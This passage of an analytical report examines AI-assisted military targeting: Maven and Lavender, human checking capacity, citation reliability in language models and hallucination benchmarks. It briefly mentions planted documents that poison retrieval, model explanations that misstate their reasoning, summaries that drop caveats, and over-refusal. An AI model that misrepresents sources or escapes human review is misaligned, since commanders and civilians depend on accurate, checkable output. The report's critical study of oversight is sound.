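There is evidence for both effects. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, got so comfortable testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he drove past his exits while dealing with emails and calls. They also discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the aircraft, although the computer was warning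 them of a stall among many other alerts. Investigations raised the concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at handling such situations.

But people can become less careful with a better tool and still make fewer mistakes overall. For a given number of outputs,

wrong outputs accepted = outputs × error rate × share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose a tool is wrong 20 times in 100, and its operator accepts half of the wrong outputs, so 10 get through. Engineers then reduce the errors to 12 in 100, but the operator becomes less careful and accepts 95 per cent of those that remain. About 11 now get through, so the result is slightly worse even though the tool is better. If the engineers instead reduce the errors to 2 in 100, no more than 2 can get through, even if the operator accepts everything.

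A more reliable tool can therefore increase the number of accepted errors only if its new error rate is higher than the rate at which errors got through before, which was 10 in 100 in this example. The concern is with modest improvements, which may leave the error rate above that level. The comparison in Lyell and Coiera's review is consistent with this, because it concerns how people respond when a tool is wrong, and an accurate tool is wrong less often. Flying has become safer with automation despite accidents like Flight 447.

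The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones, which may be false in targeting. If engineers remove the easy mistakes, such as lorries that a model labels as launchers, the rest may be more convincing, such as a former barracks that still looks military from above. The military experiments don't resolve this question either, since half the advice in the aircraft tests was wrong and ten rounds were too few for people to grow complacent.

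A unit could measure the indicators' effect on its own staff by planting known errors in exercises. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, the unit would need about 1,000 real outputs to see 20 mistakes, and it might never discover the ones that everyone accepted. Planted errors would give a count of both kinds of mistake within a day and keep operators in practice. The unit would have to tell operators how the exercise differed from real operations, because people who have just seen a tool fail 20% of the time may reject far too many outputs from one that fails 2% of the time.

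## Can checking keep up with the speed and number of AI-assisted targets?

If an analyst needs half an hour to revalidate a target, revalidating 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work. Finishing in 24 hours would require about 21 analysts working without pause, or 63 each working one eight-hour shift.

American forces worked at about this rate on the first day of the war with Iran. CSIS reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. O'Connor's similar figure also includes Israeli strikes. CENTCOM does not appear to have published how many people checked these targets or how long they spent on each.

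The half hour is an assumption. Comparing two clear photographs of a school playground might take five minutes, while finding out who uses an office building could take days.

### What 20 people can check

The 18th Airborne Corps is the usual example of how few people targeting now needs, because its cell of about 20 matched an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The two cells were different organisations, so the difference is not a staff cut, though people sometimes describe it as one. The newer cell was also firing at practice targets. The corps' commander judged progress by how efficient its targeting was, and Probasco does not report how many of the cell's choices were wrong.

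Twenty people who did nothing but check targets for an eight-hour shift could spend just under ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, 20 people could spend 72 seconds on each decision. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 people working at once. Some targets need much less time, since an officer can dismiss a tractor at a glance.

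However, staff can check records of fixed sites before the war. Two analysts working eight hours a day could revalidate 1,000 records in about a month, and ten could revalidate 5,000. Speed matters more for targets a tool finds during the fighting, because nobody can check those in advance.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed claims about rushed checking come from Gaza. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* describes several tools the Israeli military has used there. The Gospel identifies buildings, Lavender identifies suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, and Where's Daddy tracks people through their phones. Such tools reportedly produced as many targets in a month as people used to produce in a year.

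Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but that officers still treated its outputs almost like human decisions and often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

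An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could check 1,000 names in less than six hours. But checking a person's sex can only catch mistakes in which the tool marked a woman as a target. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names are wrong, and ten of those belong to women. The officer would remove the ten and approve the other 990, of which 90 would still be wrong. The error rate would fall only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, even though the officer had checked every name.

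The officers said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, and people using phones that had once belonged to militants. As with the barracks that became a clinic, the phone was the same but its user had changed.

The 10 per cent figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been about 7 to 14 per cent. The check tested whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, but affiliation alone does not determine whether the law allowed an attack on them. The error rate could also have changed later as people fled, lost phones or shared them.

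In a September 2024 question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. One tool used phone signals to estimate how many people had left an area, which is a poor guide to whether civilians remain in a particular building.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

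| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time | Unnamed officers describing an internal check |
| Reviews often lasted about 20 seconds | Unnamed officers |
| Officers treated outputs like human decisions | Unnamed officers |
| The tools used faulty or inexact data | Human Rights Watch's assessment, largely from public material |
| Lavender is only a database, and analysts check every target | Official statement, without published records |

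The two accounts may differ partly in wording. A database that ranks people by their links to militants could be a "cross-referencing tool" to the army and a targeting system to the officers who used it. But the accounts contradict each other on how carefully people checked, and only the army's records could settle that. The officers described work they knew at first hand, and six such accounts are stronger evidence than one. Later articles that mention the 20-second reviews add little evidence. Arab Reform Initiative attributes the figure to "reporting", and an article in Just Security cites reports that operators treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions. Both probably rely on the same officers.

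The death toll does not show Lavender's error rate either. Arab Reform Initiative cites Israeli military data showing that five in six of the Palestinians whom Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. But a strike on a correctly identified fighter at home can also kill his family and neighbours. The New York Times found that the army had raised the number of civilians whom officers could put at risk in a strike from 10 to 20. Better identification would not prevent civilian deaths that the commander had already accepted.

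### Somalia before and after Maven

Comparing strikes over time might show how a tool affects civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition models arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

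| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The earlier strikes killed at least 0.39 civilians each on average, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

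The higher share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that targeting became less careful. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

US policy changed at nearly the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

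Dividing the deaths between "more strikes" and "deadlier strikes" doesn't isolate AI's effect. Maven was supposed to find more targets, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. Looser rules could also have caused some of them, and could have hidden any improvement in accuracy.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with other strikes in the same months under the same rules. Information about which strikes used Maven is classified, and for some strikes it may not exist. The Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. Researchers could also examine separately the months after the rules changed but before Maven arrived, which the Airwars comparison counts as "before". The whole "before" period had only 64 strikes, so those months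 might include too few to show much.

Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

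### Can the same tools speed up checking?

Supporters argue that software can give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to half the day, analysts would have four hours for analysis, nearly 17 times as much.

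How much analysis each target gets depends on how much the number of targets grows. If the number rose tenfold, each would get about 1.7 times as much analysis as before. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting another five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition. If the number of targets rose fiftyfold, each would get a third as much analysis as before.

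Maven also puts evidence on one screen. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A Pentagon official said targeting staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. An analyst who sees a "barracks" label beside a recent image of a playground can notice the contradiction without searching another database. Software can make the same comparison for every target on the list, and the changes to Maven after the Minab strike are meant to do this.

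Some data will go unchecked unless a machine checks it. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people.

The evidence on whether checking can keep up is mostly about speed. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it measures neither. Planted errors could also test this claim, if staff had the same amount of time to find them with and without the tool.

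A strike in Syria shows how a tool can speed up finding targets without improving the checks on them. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the strike killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not learn from that detection who was in it.

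The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, considered the problem at a hearing on 16 September 2026. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), says that existing law already provides important protections, but that experts disagree about whether these are sufficient.

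The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so supporters of the tools have made their case mainly elsewhere. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that it is critical to distinguish AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. Admiral Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said in a statement quoted by Newswav that humans will always make the final decisions.

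The witnesses' concern applies even if Deptula and Cooper are right about who decides. An officer with 20 seconds and no other evidence has the authority to reject a target but little basis for doing so. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would require humans to make the final decision to use lethal force. If a law required only this, officers could still approve targets in 20 seconds.

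### Limits, holds and audits

One remedy is to limit how many targets a headquarters may accept in a day to the number its staff can check:

daily limit = analysts × hours each works ÷ hours per check

Twenty analysts who each work eight hours a day and need half an hour per check can check 320 targets a day. If the tool nominates 1,000 targets a day and nobody limits the list, the other 680 will go unchecked each day. The staff will have to let a backlog build up, rush the checks, or strike unchecked targets.

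A commander can raise a daily limit by declaring that a check takes five minutes, so somebody outside the targeting cell should set what a check must at least include, such as an image from the past month and a search for schools and hospitals. A strict limit could also endanger troops if a launcher appears after the day's quota is used up, so it makes more sense for planned strikes on fixed sites than for strikes in self-defence.

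Another remedy is a mandatory hold, under which software keeps an old record off the strike list until somebody revalidates it. This directs analysts to the records where checking is most likely to matter. If 300 of 1,000 records have passed the age limit for their type of site, revalidating them at half an hour each takes 150 hours, which 19 analysts can do in one eight-hour shift.

If a senior officer can release the whole list with one signature, a hold is no better than the warnings before the Minab strike. Requiring a separate written reason for each record would allow exceptions in an emergency but make them slow to use for hundreds of targets. The software should also accept only a new image or report as proof of revalidation, so that staff under pressure can't simply reset a record's date. Like warnings about age, holds still can't catch a recent misidentification.

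Sampling audits can measure what the other checks miss. Before a headquarters strikes from a list of 1,000 approved targets, a separate team could choose 50 at random and revalidate them thoroughly. At half an hour per target, this would take 25 hours of analysts' time, or slightly more than three eight-hour shifts. A rule to hold the whole list if the team finds three or more errors would stop a list with a 10 per cent error rate about 89 per cent of the time, and one with a 2 per cent error rate about 8 per cent of the time.

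An audit of this size is unlikely to save a particular building, since a single wrong record has only a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. Its purpose is to keep a list with too many errors from being used. The auditors need evidence that the original staff did not use, or they will repeat the original staff's mistakes.

The Gaza reports show how an audit can become a reason to stop checking individuals. According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of Lavender's outputs, found that about 90 per cent were right, and then authorised officers to adopt the tool's lists widely. A headquarters should set its maximum error rate before it sees the audit result, and still require individual checks when a list passes.

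Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would end the pressure that fast nominations put on staff, and it is easier to justify while armed forces publish no error rates. But it would also remove software that might find contradictions, and it would leave old errors in human-made databases.

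Limits, holds and audits all need people, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff best suited to the work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The department also stopped developing a database to track civilian harm, which could have shown which kinds of record most often lead to mistaken strikes. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the administration ended a 2022 programme that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack.

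Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm assessments. It could help nine people review more files. But if it uses the same databases as the targeting software, it may repeat the same outdated label, and the second check would then add little to the first.

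## Do the same indicators work for forecasts, plans and text from language models?

A commander who doubts the label "barracks" can send a drone to look at the building, but can't check a forecast of next week's battle that way. Planning tools now propose courses of action and estimate what an enemy intends, and language models write summaries that staff read before a decision. Pfaff accepts that provenance, validation and calibration are a sound basis for trusting descriptions of the present, but argues that they help least when an output is about the future.

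A plan's result is weak evidence of how good the advice was. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a meaningless pattern in the data. If one tool's plans worked 60 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent, testers would need the results of nearly 390 plans from each tool to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No headquarters fights that many comparable battles or sees how the plans it rejected would have turned out. Pfaff therefore thinks that computational reliabilism, which bases trust on a process's record of true results, is better suited to a tool that finds tanks than to one that writes plans.

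### Puzzles and mysteries

In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle or matching a radio signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer, and more data and computing power often bring people closer to it. A mystery involves things like intent, deception and how an enemy will adapt, and more data does not automatically solve it.

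Pfaff is not quite consistent about whether mysteries have answers. In his shorter essay, he says they have no objectively correct solution, but in the longer study he says they may have one that people cannot recognise when they find it. The difference matters for judging data. If an enemy general has signed an order to attack on Thursday, the intent is a fact, and the provenance of an intercepted copy of the order is very important. If the general is still waiting to see what the other side does, there is no decision to discover yet.

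Some forecasts can also be scored quickly. If an analyst gives a 70 per cent chance of an attack within 48 hours, the headquarters will know within two days whether it came. After a hundred such forecasts, it can check whether attacks followed about 70 times. Calibration is therefore more useful for short, repeated predictions than Pfaff's general argument suggests. But if the commander responds to a warning by sending reinforcements, and the enemy calls off the attack as a result, a correct forecast will look like a false alarm. Staff should record what the commander did after each forecast and count these cases separately.

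Plans also contain puzzles. Pfaff reports that Scale Donovan, an AI planning assistant, cannot calculate with terrain or movement rates, so its language model's figures for them are guesses. Developers could fix this by connecting the model to route-planning software. Until they do, staff can check the arithmetic themselves. A column that has to cover 90 kilometres at 15 kilometres an hour needs six hours, so a plan that allows four is wrong regardless of what the enemy intends.

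### Three kinds of fit

For mysteries, Pfaff wants commanders to judge the whole arrangement of people, data and software by how well it suits the situation. He calls this "fit", by analogy with biology. A mosquito has limited mental abilities but can sense what it needs to survive. Similarly, a headquarters needs to understand the battlefield only well enough to adapt faster than its enemy.

Much of the reasoning involved is abduction, which starts from a surprising observation and looks for the most plausible explanation. An abductive conclusion may be false even if its premises are true, so staff should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

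Pfaff proposes 13 metrics in three groups. The table gives some of them.

| Kind of fit | What it covers | Some of the metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system shows the situation accurately and clearly | Fidelity, detection of anomalies, display of uncertainty |
| Inferential | Whether people and software produce sensible explanations | Plausibility, coherence, value for guiding action |
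| Output and adaptive | Whether decisions are good and improve with experience | Decision quality, response to feedback, capacity to reassess |

Staff can calculate some of these. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model flags 40 enemy formations as unusual, 20 of them really are, and it misses 5 others, its precision is 50 per cent (20 of 40), its recall is 80 per cent (20 of 25) and its F1 score is 0.62. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A commander who fears a missed ambush much more than a wasted drone flight should look at recall separately.

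Other metrics depend on people's opinions. To score plausibility, staff list the competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and rate how well each one accounts for the evidence. An explanation is coherent if it doesn't contradict itself or what the staff already know. One that fits the last hour's sensor reports but requires fuel the enemy does not have is incoherent.

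### The vehicles in the valley

Pfaff's main example is a hypothetical group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. A model flags them because they are too far apart for a normal defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suggest that the formation could be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as an air-defence battery. They have the model search for radio and radar signals, supply vehicles and communications that would fit either explanation. The model also searches earlier reports for precedents and updates its assessment as new data arrives.

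Representational fit comes first, because the odd spacing may be an error. A vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, so if software puts sightings from different minutes on one map, a tight column can look widely scattered. The staff could detect this from the recorded time of each sighting, and would then have no reason to attribute the spacing to enemy behaviour.

If the spacing is real, the staff have to compare explanations for it. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the vehicles are guarding a battery, a 30 per cent chance of a feint, and a 40 per cent chance that the crews are spreading out as a routine precaution against drones. A sensor then picks up a short radar transmission. The staff would expect such a transmission 60 per cent of the time if there were a battery, 20 per cent if it were a feint and 10 per cent if the spacing were routine.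 The probability of a battery therefore rises to 64 per cent, while that of a feint falls to 21 per cent and that of routine spacing to 14 per cent.

An analyst objects that an enemy staging a feint would switch on a radar deliberately, so the staff should expect a transmission as often from a feint as from a real battery. The probabilities then become 45 per cent for a battery, 45 per cent for a feint and 10 per cent for routine spacing. The signal and its provenance have not changed, but the signal no longer helps the staff tell a battery from a feint. Better records about the signal cannot show how cunning the enemy is, and Pfaff's argument is most convincing on this point.

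Adaptive fit is about what the headquarters does next. It could look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as lorries repeatedly delivering missiles to the same place, and lower its estimate of the chance that a battery is there if none appear. Pfaff wants staff to rescore all the metrics in each cycle and watch how the scores change.

He does not say what the vehicles were doing, so the example explains his method but does not show that it works. He compares it with an older, slower process in which separate staff sections correlate the evidence by hand, and he admits that this process is an intentional straw man.

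### Can staff measure fit before they act?

Several of the metrics depend on whether users think a system is helping them, so a persuasive but wrong system could score well. For instance, Pfaff would judge intelligibility partly by whether outputs lead to what commanders and staff consider effective action.

The problem is worst with "cognitive resonance", which Pfaff takes from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz and recommends as a design standard. They define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. A tool that always recommended what the commander already wanted would score 1. Pfaff warns that trusting outputs because they agree with experience can reinforce people's biases, and resonance could do the same. It may help show whether people understand a tool's recommendations,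 but a high score is not evidence that the recommendations are right.

Another difficulty is that, as Pfaff acknowledges, nobody can fully assess a decision's quality until after it has been carried out. He hopes that patterns over many cycles will give earlier warning, but the enemy also changes from one cycle to the next. Exercises can partly solve this problem, because the officer playing the enemy can write down the real plan in advance and the organisers can then compare it with the staff's explanations. However, an officer from the same army may not think like the real enemy.

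Pfaff does not set pass marks for the metrics or report a trial of them. The metrics are best treated as questions for staff to ask, and they do not replace checks on data. His own scheme still requires those checks, because it includes accurate, up-to-date information under representational fit.

A forecast also inherits the uncertainty of the facts behind it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the battery exists. If it does, the staff put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, and if it does not, at 10 per cent. The overall chance is

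0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58 per cent.

If the staff then learn that both reports of the battery came from one unreliable informant, and halve the probability that the battery is there to 40 per cent, the chance of an attack falls to 34 per cent. Checking provenance can therefore give a commander good reason to doubt a forecast, but much weaker reason to believe one, because the enemy can still do something unexpected when every fact behind the forecast is right.

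### Can a commander trust a language model's citations?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from its training data and whatever text is in front of it. By itself it has no list of the documents behind each sentence. Developers can supply documents through retrieval, which typically works like this:

1. Software divides a collection of reports into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
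2. It does the same with the user's question and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It gives these passages to the model along with the question, each with an identifier.
4. The model writes an answer and puts identifiers after the sentences, or another program adds them afterwards.

Retrieval lets an officer open the source behind an answer, which is much better than having no source. But a sentence that cites a real source can still be false or exaggerated. The model may combine two passages and cite only one, or add a claim from its training data. The search may return an old report because its wording matches the question more closely than a newer report's does. Someone may also have planted a false document where the software would retrieve it.

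Suppose an intelligence report on the walled compound reads: "A new source, whose reliability we cannot judge, heard in March that soldiers may still use the north building." A model could shorten this to "Soldiers use the compound" and cite the report. The cited report is real and about the right place, but the summary leaves out the date, the word "may", the specific building, and the fact that the claim is hearsay from a source of unknown reliability.

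Summaries tend to lose such details because they are meant to be short, and "soldiers use the compound" looks like the main point. More is lost each time a summary is itself summarised. If each round keeps 80 per cent of the caveats, only about half will remain after three rounds. Software can prevent some of this by storing the date and source grade in separate fields and automatically copying them next to every sentence that relies on the report, so that the model can't leave them out.

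An officer checking a citation needs to establish that the document exists, that the cited passage supports the sentence, and that the passage is true. Software can easily check that the document exists. A person can compare the sentence with the passage, as can another model, though less reliably, and this is easiest if the display puts them side by side. Judging whether the passage is true depends on the provenance and quality of the original report, as it would if no language model were involved.

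Asking a language model to explain its answer is a poor way to check it. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the US Air Force's Air University, Perry (2026) notes that models' explanations sometimes do not reflect how they reached an answer, especially after a leading question.

Public evidence suggests that misrepresentation is common. Voronoi, a data graphics site, reports 2025 tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which public AI assistants answering questions about the news misrepresented its content in 45 per cent of cases. The broadcasters also found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of answers. Newer models may do better, and a military tool that searches a fixed set of reports may have a very different error rate. A headquarters would have to measure its own tool's error rate by comparing a random sample of the tool's sentences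 with the passages they cite.

### How often do models guess?

When retrieval finds nothing useful, the model has to decline to answer or guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they have to rely on what they learned in training. The firm used a language model to generate the first version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. When the test launched in November 2025, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer (hallucinate) than a correct one.

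Models now know much more, but they still differ greatly in how often they guess. The current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), gives a "hallucination rate" of 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort imply a rate of about 57 per cent.

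That does not mean that 57 per cent of Claude Fable 5.2's answers are false. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and shows how often it gives a wrong answer to them. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can therefore have a high rate and still make few mistakes.

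At maximum effort, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. Wrong answers therefore make up about 57 per cent of the 21 per cent of questions it does not get right. The table compares these results with those of two invented models, counting partial answers as declined.

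| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 600 | 16 | 384 | 4% | 3% |
| Invented small model | 100 | 72 | 828 | 8% | 42% |

An officer with an answer on the screen needs the figure in the last column. The small model has a low hallucination rate because it declines most questions, but when it does answer, it is wrong 42 per cent of the time. This could happen with real models too. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the test, at 8 per cent.

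Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 beats the invented cautious model by 67 to about 58. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model is better. For a question such as whether a building is a hospital, most commanders would probably put the ratio far higher.

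A model can get a low rate by refusing questions it could answer correctly. The formula treats all unanswered questions alike, so a model that refused questions about weapons for safety reasons would look the same as one that declined questions because it lacked the answers. Perry notes that an older model, Llama 2, refused many harmless requests. Accuracy also depends somewhat on settings. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 77 per cent of the questions correctly at high effort and 79 per cent at maximum effort, so a buyer should ask for results at the setting that staff will use.

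Artificial Analysis keeps some of the test's questions private to protect against developers who train their models on the public ones. When it launched the current version, 86 models scored almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones. But the questions are not about military intelligence. The test also does not measure whether a model reports a document's contents accurately, so a model that rarely guesses from memory could still drop the word "may" from a summary.

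### Labels for machine-made intelligence

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has begun to label machine-produced intelligence reports. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency was sending out products that no human had worked on, using a standard template that identifies them as AI-generated.

A commander can learn from the label how the agency made the report, but not how likely the report is to be right. To use the label as an indicator, the commander also needs to know the error rates for machine-made and analysts' reports. If 6 per cent of machine-made reports and 5 per cent of analysts' reports on similar subjects are wrong, the label is little reason to doubt the report. If the figures are 15 and 5 per cent, it is a good reason to ask an analyst to look at the image. Without any figures, some officers may reject good reports because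 a machine made them, as the Israeli experiments on strike approvals suggest, while others may assume that the agency checked every report before sending it out.

The label also helps commanders count sources. Two machine-made reports about the compound may come from the same model and the same photograph, and a commander who sees both labels can ask whether they do. A more informative label would give the model's version, the date of the image and whether an analyst had reviewed the result. It would also need to cover mixed products, such as a machine's draft in which an analyst corrected one line, or a machine's summary of an analyst's report that leaves out the caveats.

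### Perry's weighted scheme

Perry, a US Air Force officer, proposes that commanders judge language models somewhat as they judge junior lieutenants, by character, competence and control. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, privacy and robustness (coping with messy or unfamiliar inputs). Control covers whether people can understand a model's outputs and trace where they came from.

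Perry weights 22 metrics from 0.8 to 1.5 according to their importance in war. He gives the highest weights to a model's internal knowledge and its ability to stick to the facts when a prompt contains false information. Resistance to hallucination has a weight of 1.4, and resistance to flattering the user has a weight of 1.1. Privacy has the lowest weight because he expects secure networks to provide much of the protection.

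Setting priorities before choosing a model is sensible, but the weights do not match Perry's own priorities. They add up to 26.9, with 52 per cent for character, 39 per cent for competence and 10 per cent for control. Character has the largest share because it has more metrics, even though Perry calls factual accuracy non-negotiable. If every metric ran from 0 to 1, a model that scored 0 on the two most important metrics and 1 on the rest would get 89 per cent of the available points. A minimum score for each essential quality would rule out such a model.

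Perry compared how models ranked on the most important metrics, because the measurements used scales too different to combine into weighted totals. He judged the models from OpenAI and Meta the strongest. His data came from a 2024 benchmark of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the ranking can't be used to judge current models. His weights could still be useful with new test results.

The benchmark had no measurements for control, the part most relevant to citations. Perry proposes an Attribution Traceability Score, which would show whether people can trace a model's recommendation to particular inputs, decisions or human actions, but he gives no formula. For a tool that writes intelligence summaries, one simple version would be the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. If auditors checked 200 random sentences and found full support for 170, the score would be 85 per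 cent. They could also count how many sentences kept the original date, source grade and caveats.

Perry argues that commanders should not demand explanations in the middle of a fight, when delay can be fatal, and should trace a model's reasoning afterwards. This is reasonable for explanations of what happened inside the model, which nobody could evaluate under fire. But an officer can check the source of a factual claim in a few seconds by reading one dated sentence from the original report. The officer may find that "soldiers use the compound" began as something a new source heard in March.

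## Who is responsible when a decision rested on bad data, and what records would show it?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but the same duty exists in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Rona (2026) writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the United States does not dispute this.

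Natali Gbele explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that "feasible" means practicable at the time and in the circumstances. A platoon under fire may have seconds to look at a house. The officers who planned the first day of the Iran war had much longer because, as Boothby notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), it followed a protracted military build-up. Gbele also notes that journalists identified the school from open sources alone. They already knew which building to look at, but a search for schools near each target would not have required that knowledge.

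Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, says attackers must gather as much relevant information as possible beforehand and should not be judged with hindsight. Having little information on file is therefore a poor defence if the staff could easily have added more. According to a legal text quoted in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026), attackers who have no drones available must still consider other practical ways to check.

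A commander who honestly believes that a clinic is a barracks does not intend to attack a clinic. This mistake of fact can defeat a criminal charge that requires intent, even if the belief was careless. But an honest mistake doesn't show that the commander did everything feasible to check the target. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the American view is that an attack can be lawful if the attacker believed, reasonably and in good faith, that the target was lawful.

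The law also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a building normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. Stale data can keep attackers from applying this presumption, because nobody reading a file that lists the building as a barracks has any doubt about its use. A warning that the record needs revalidation is one way to create that doubt.

### What does a warning change?

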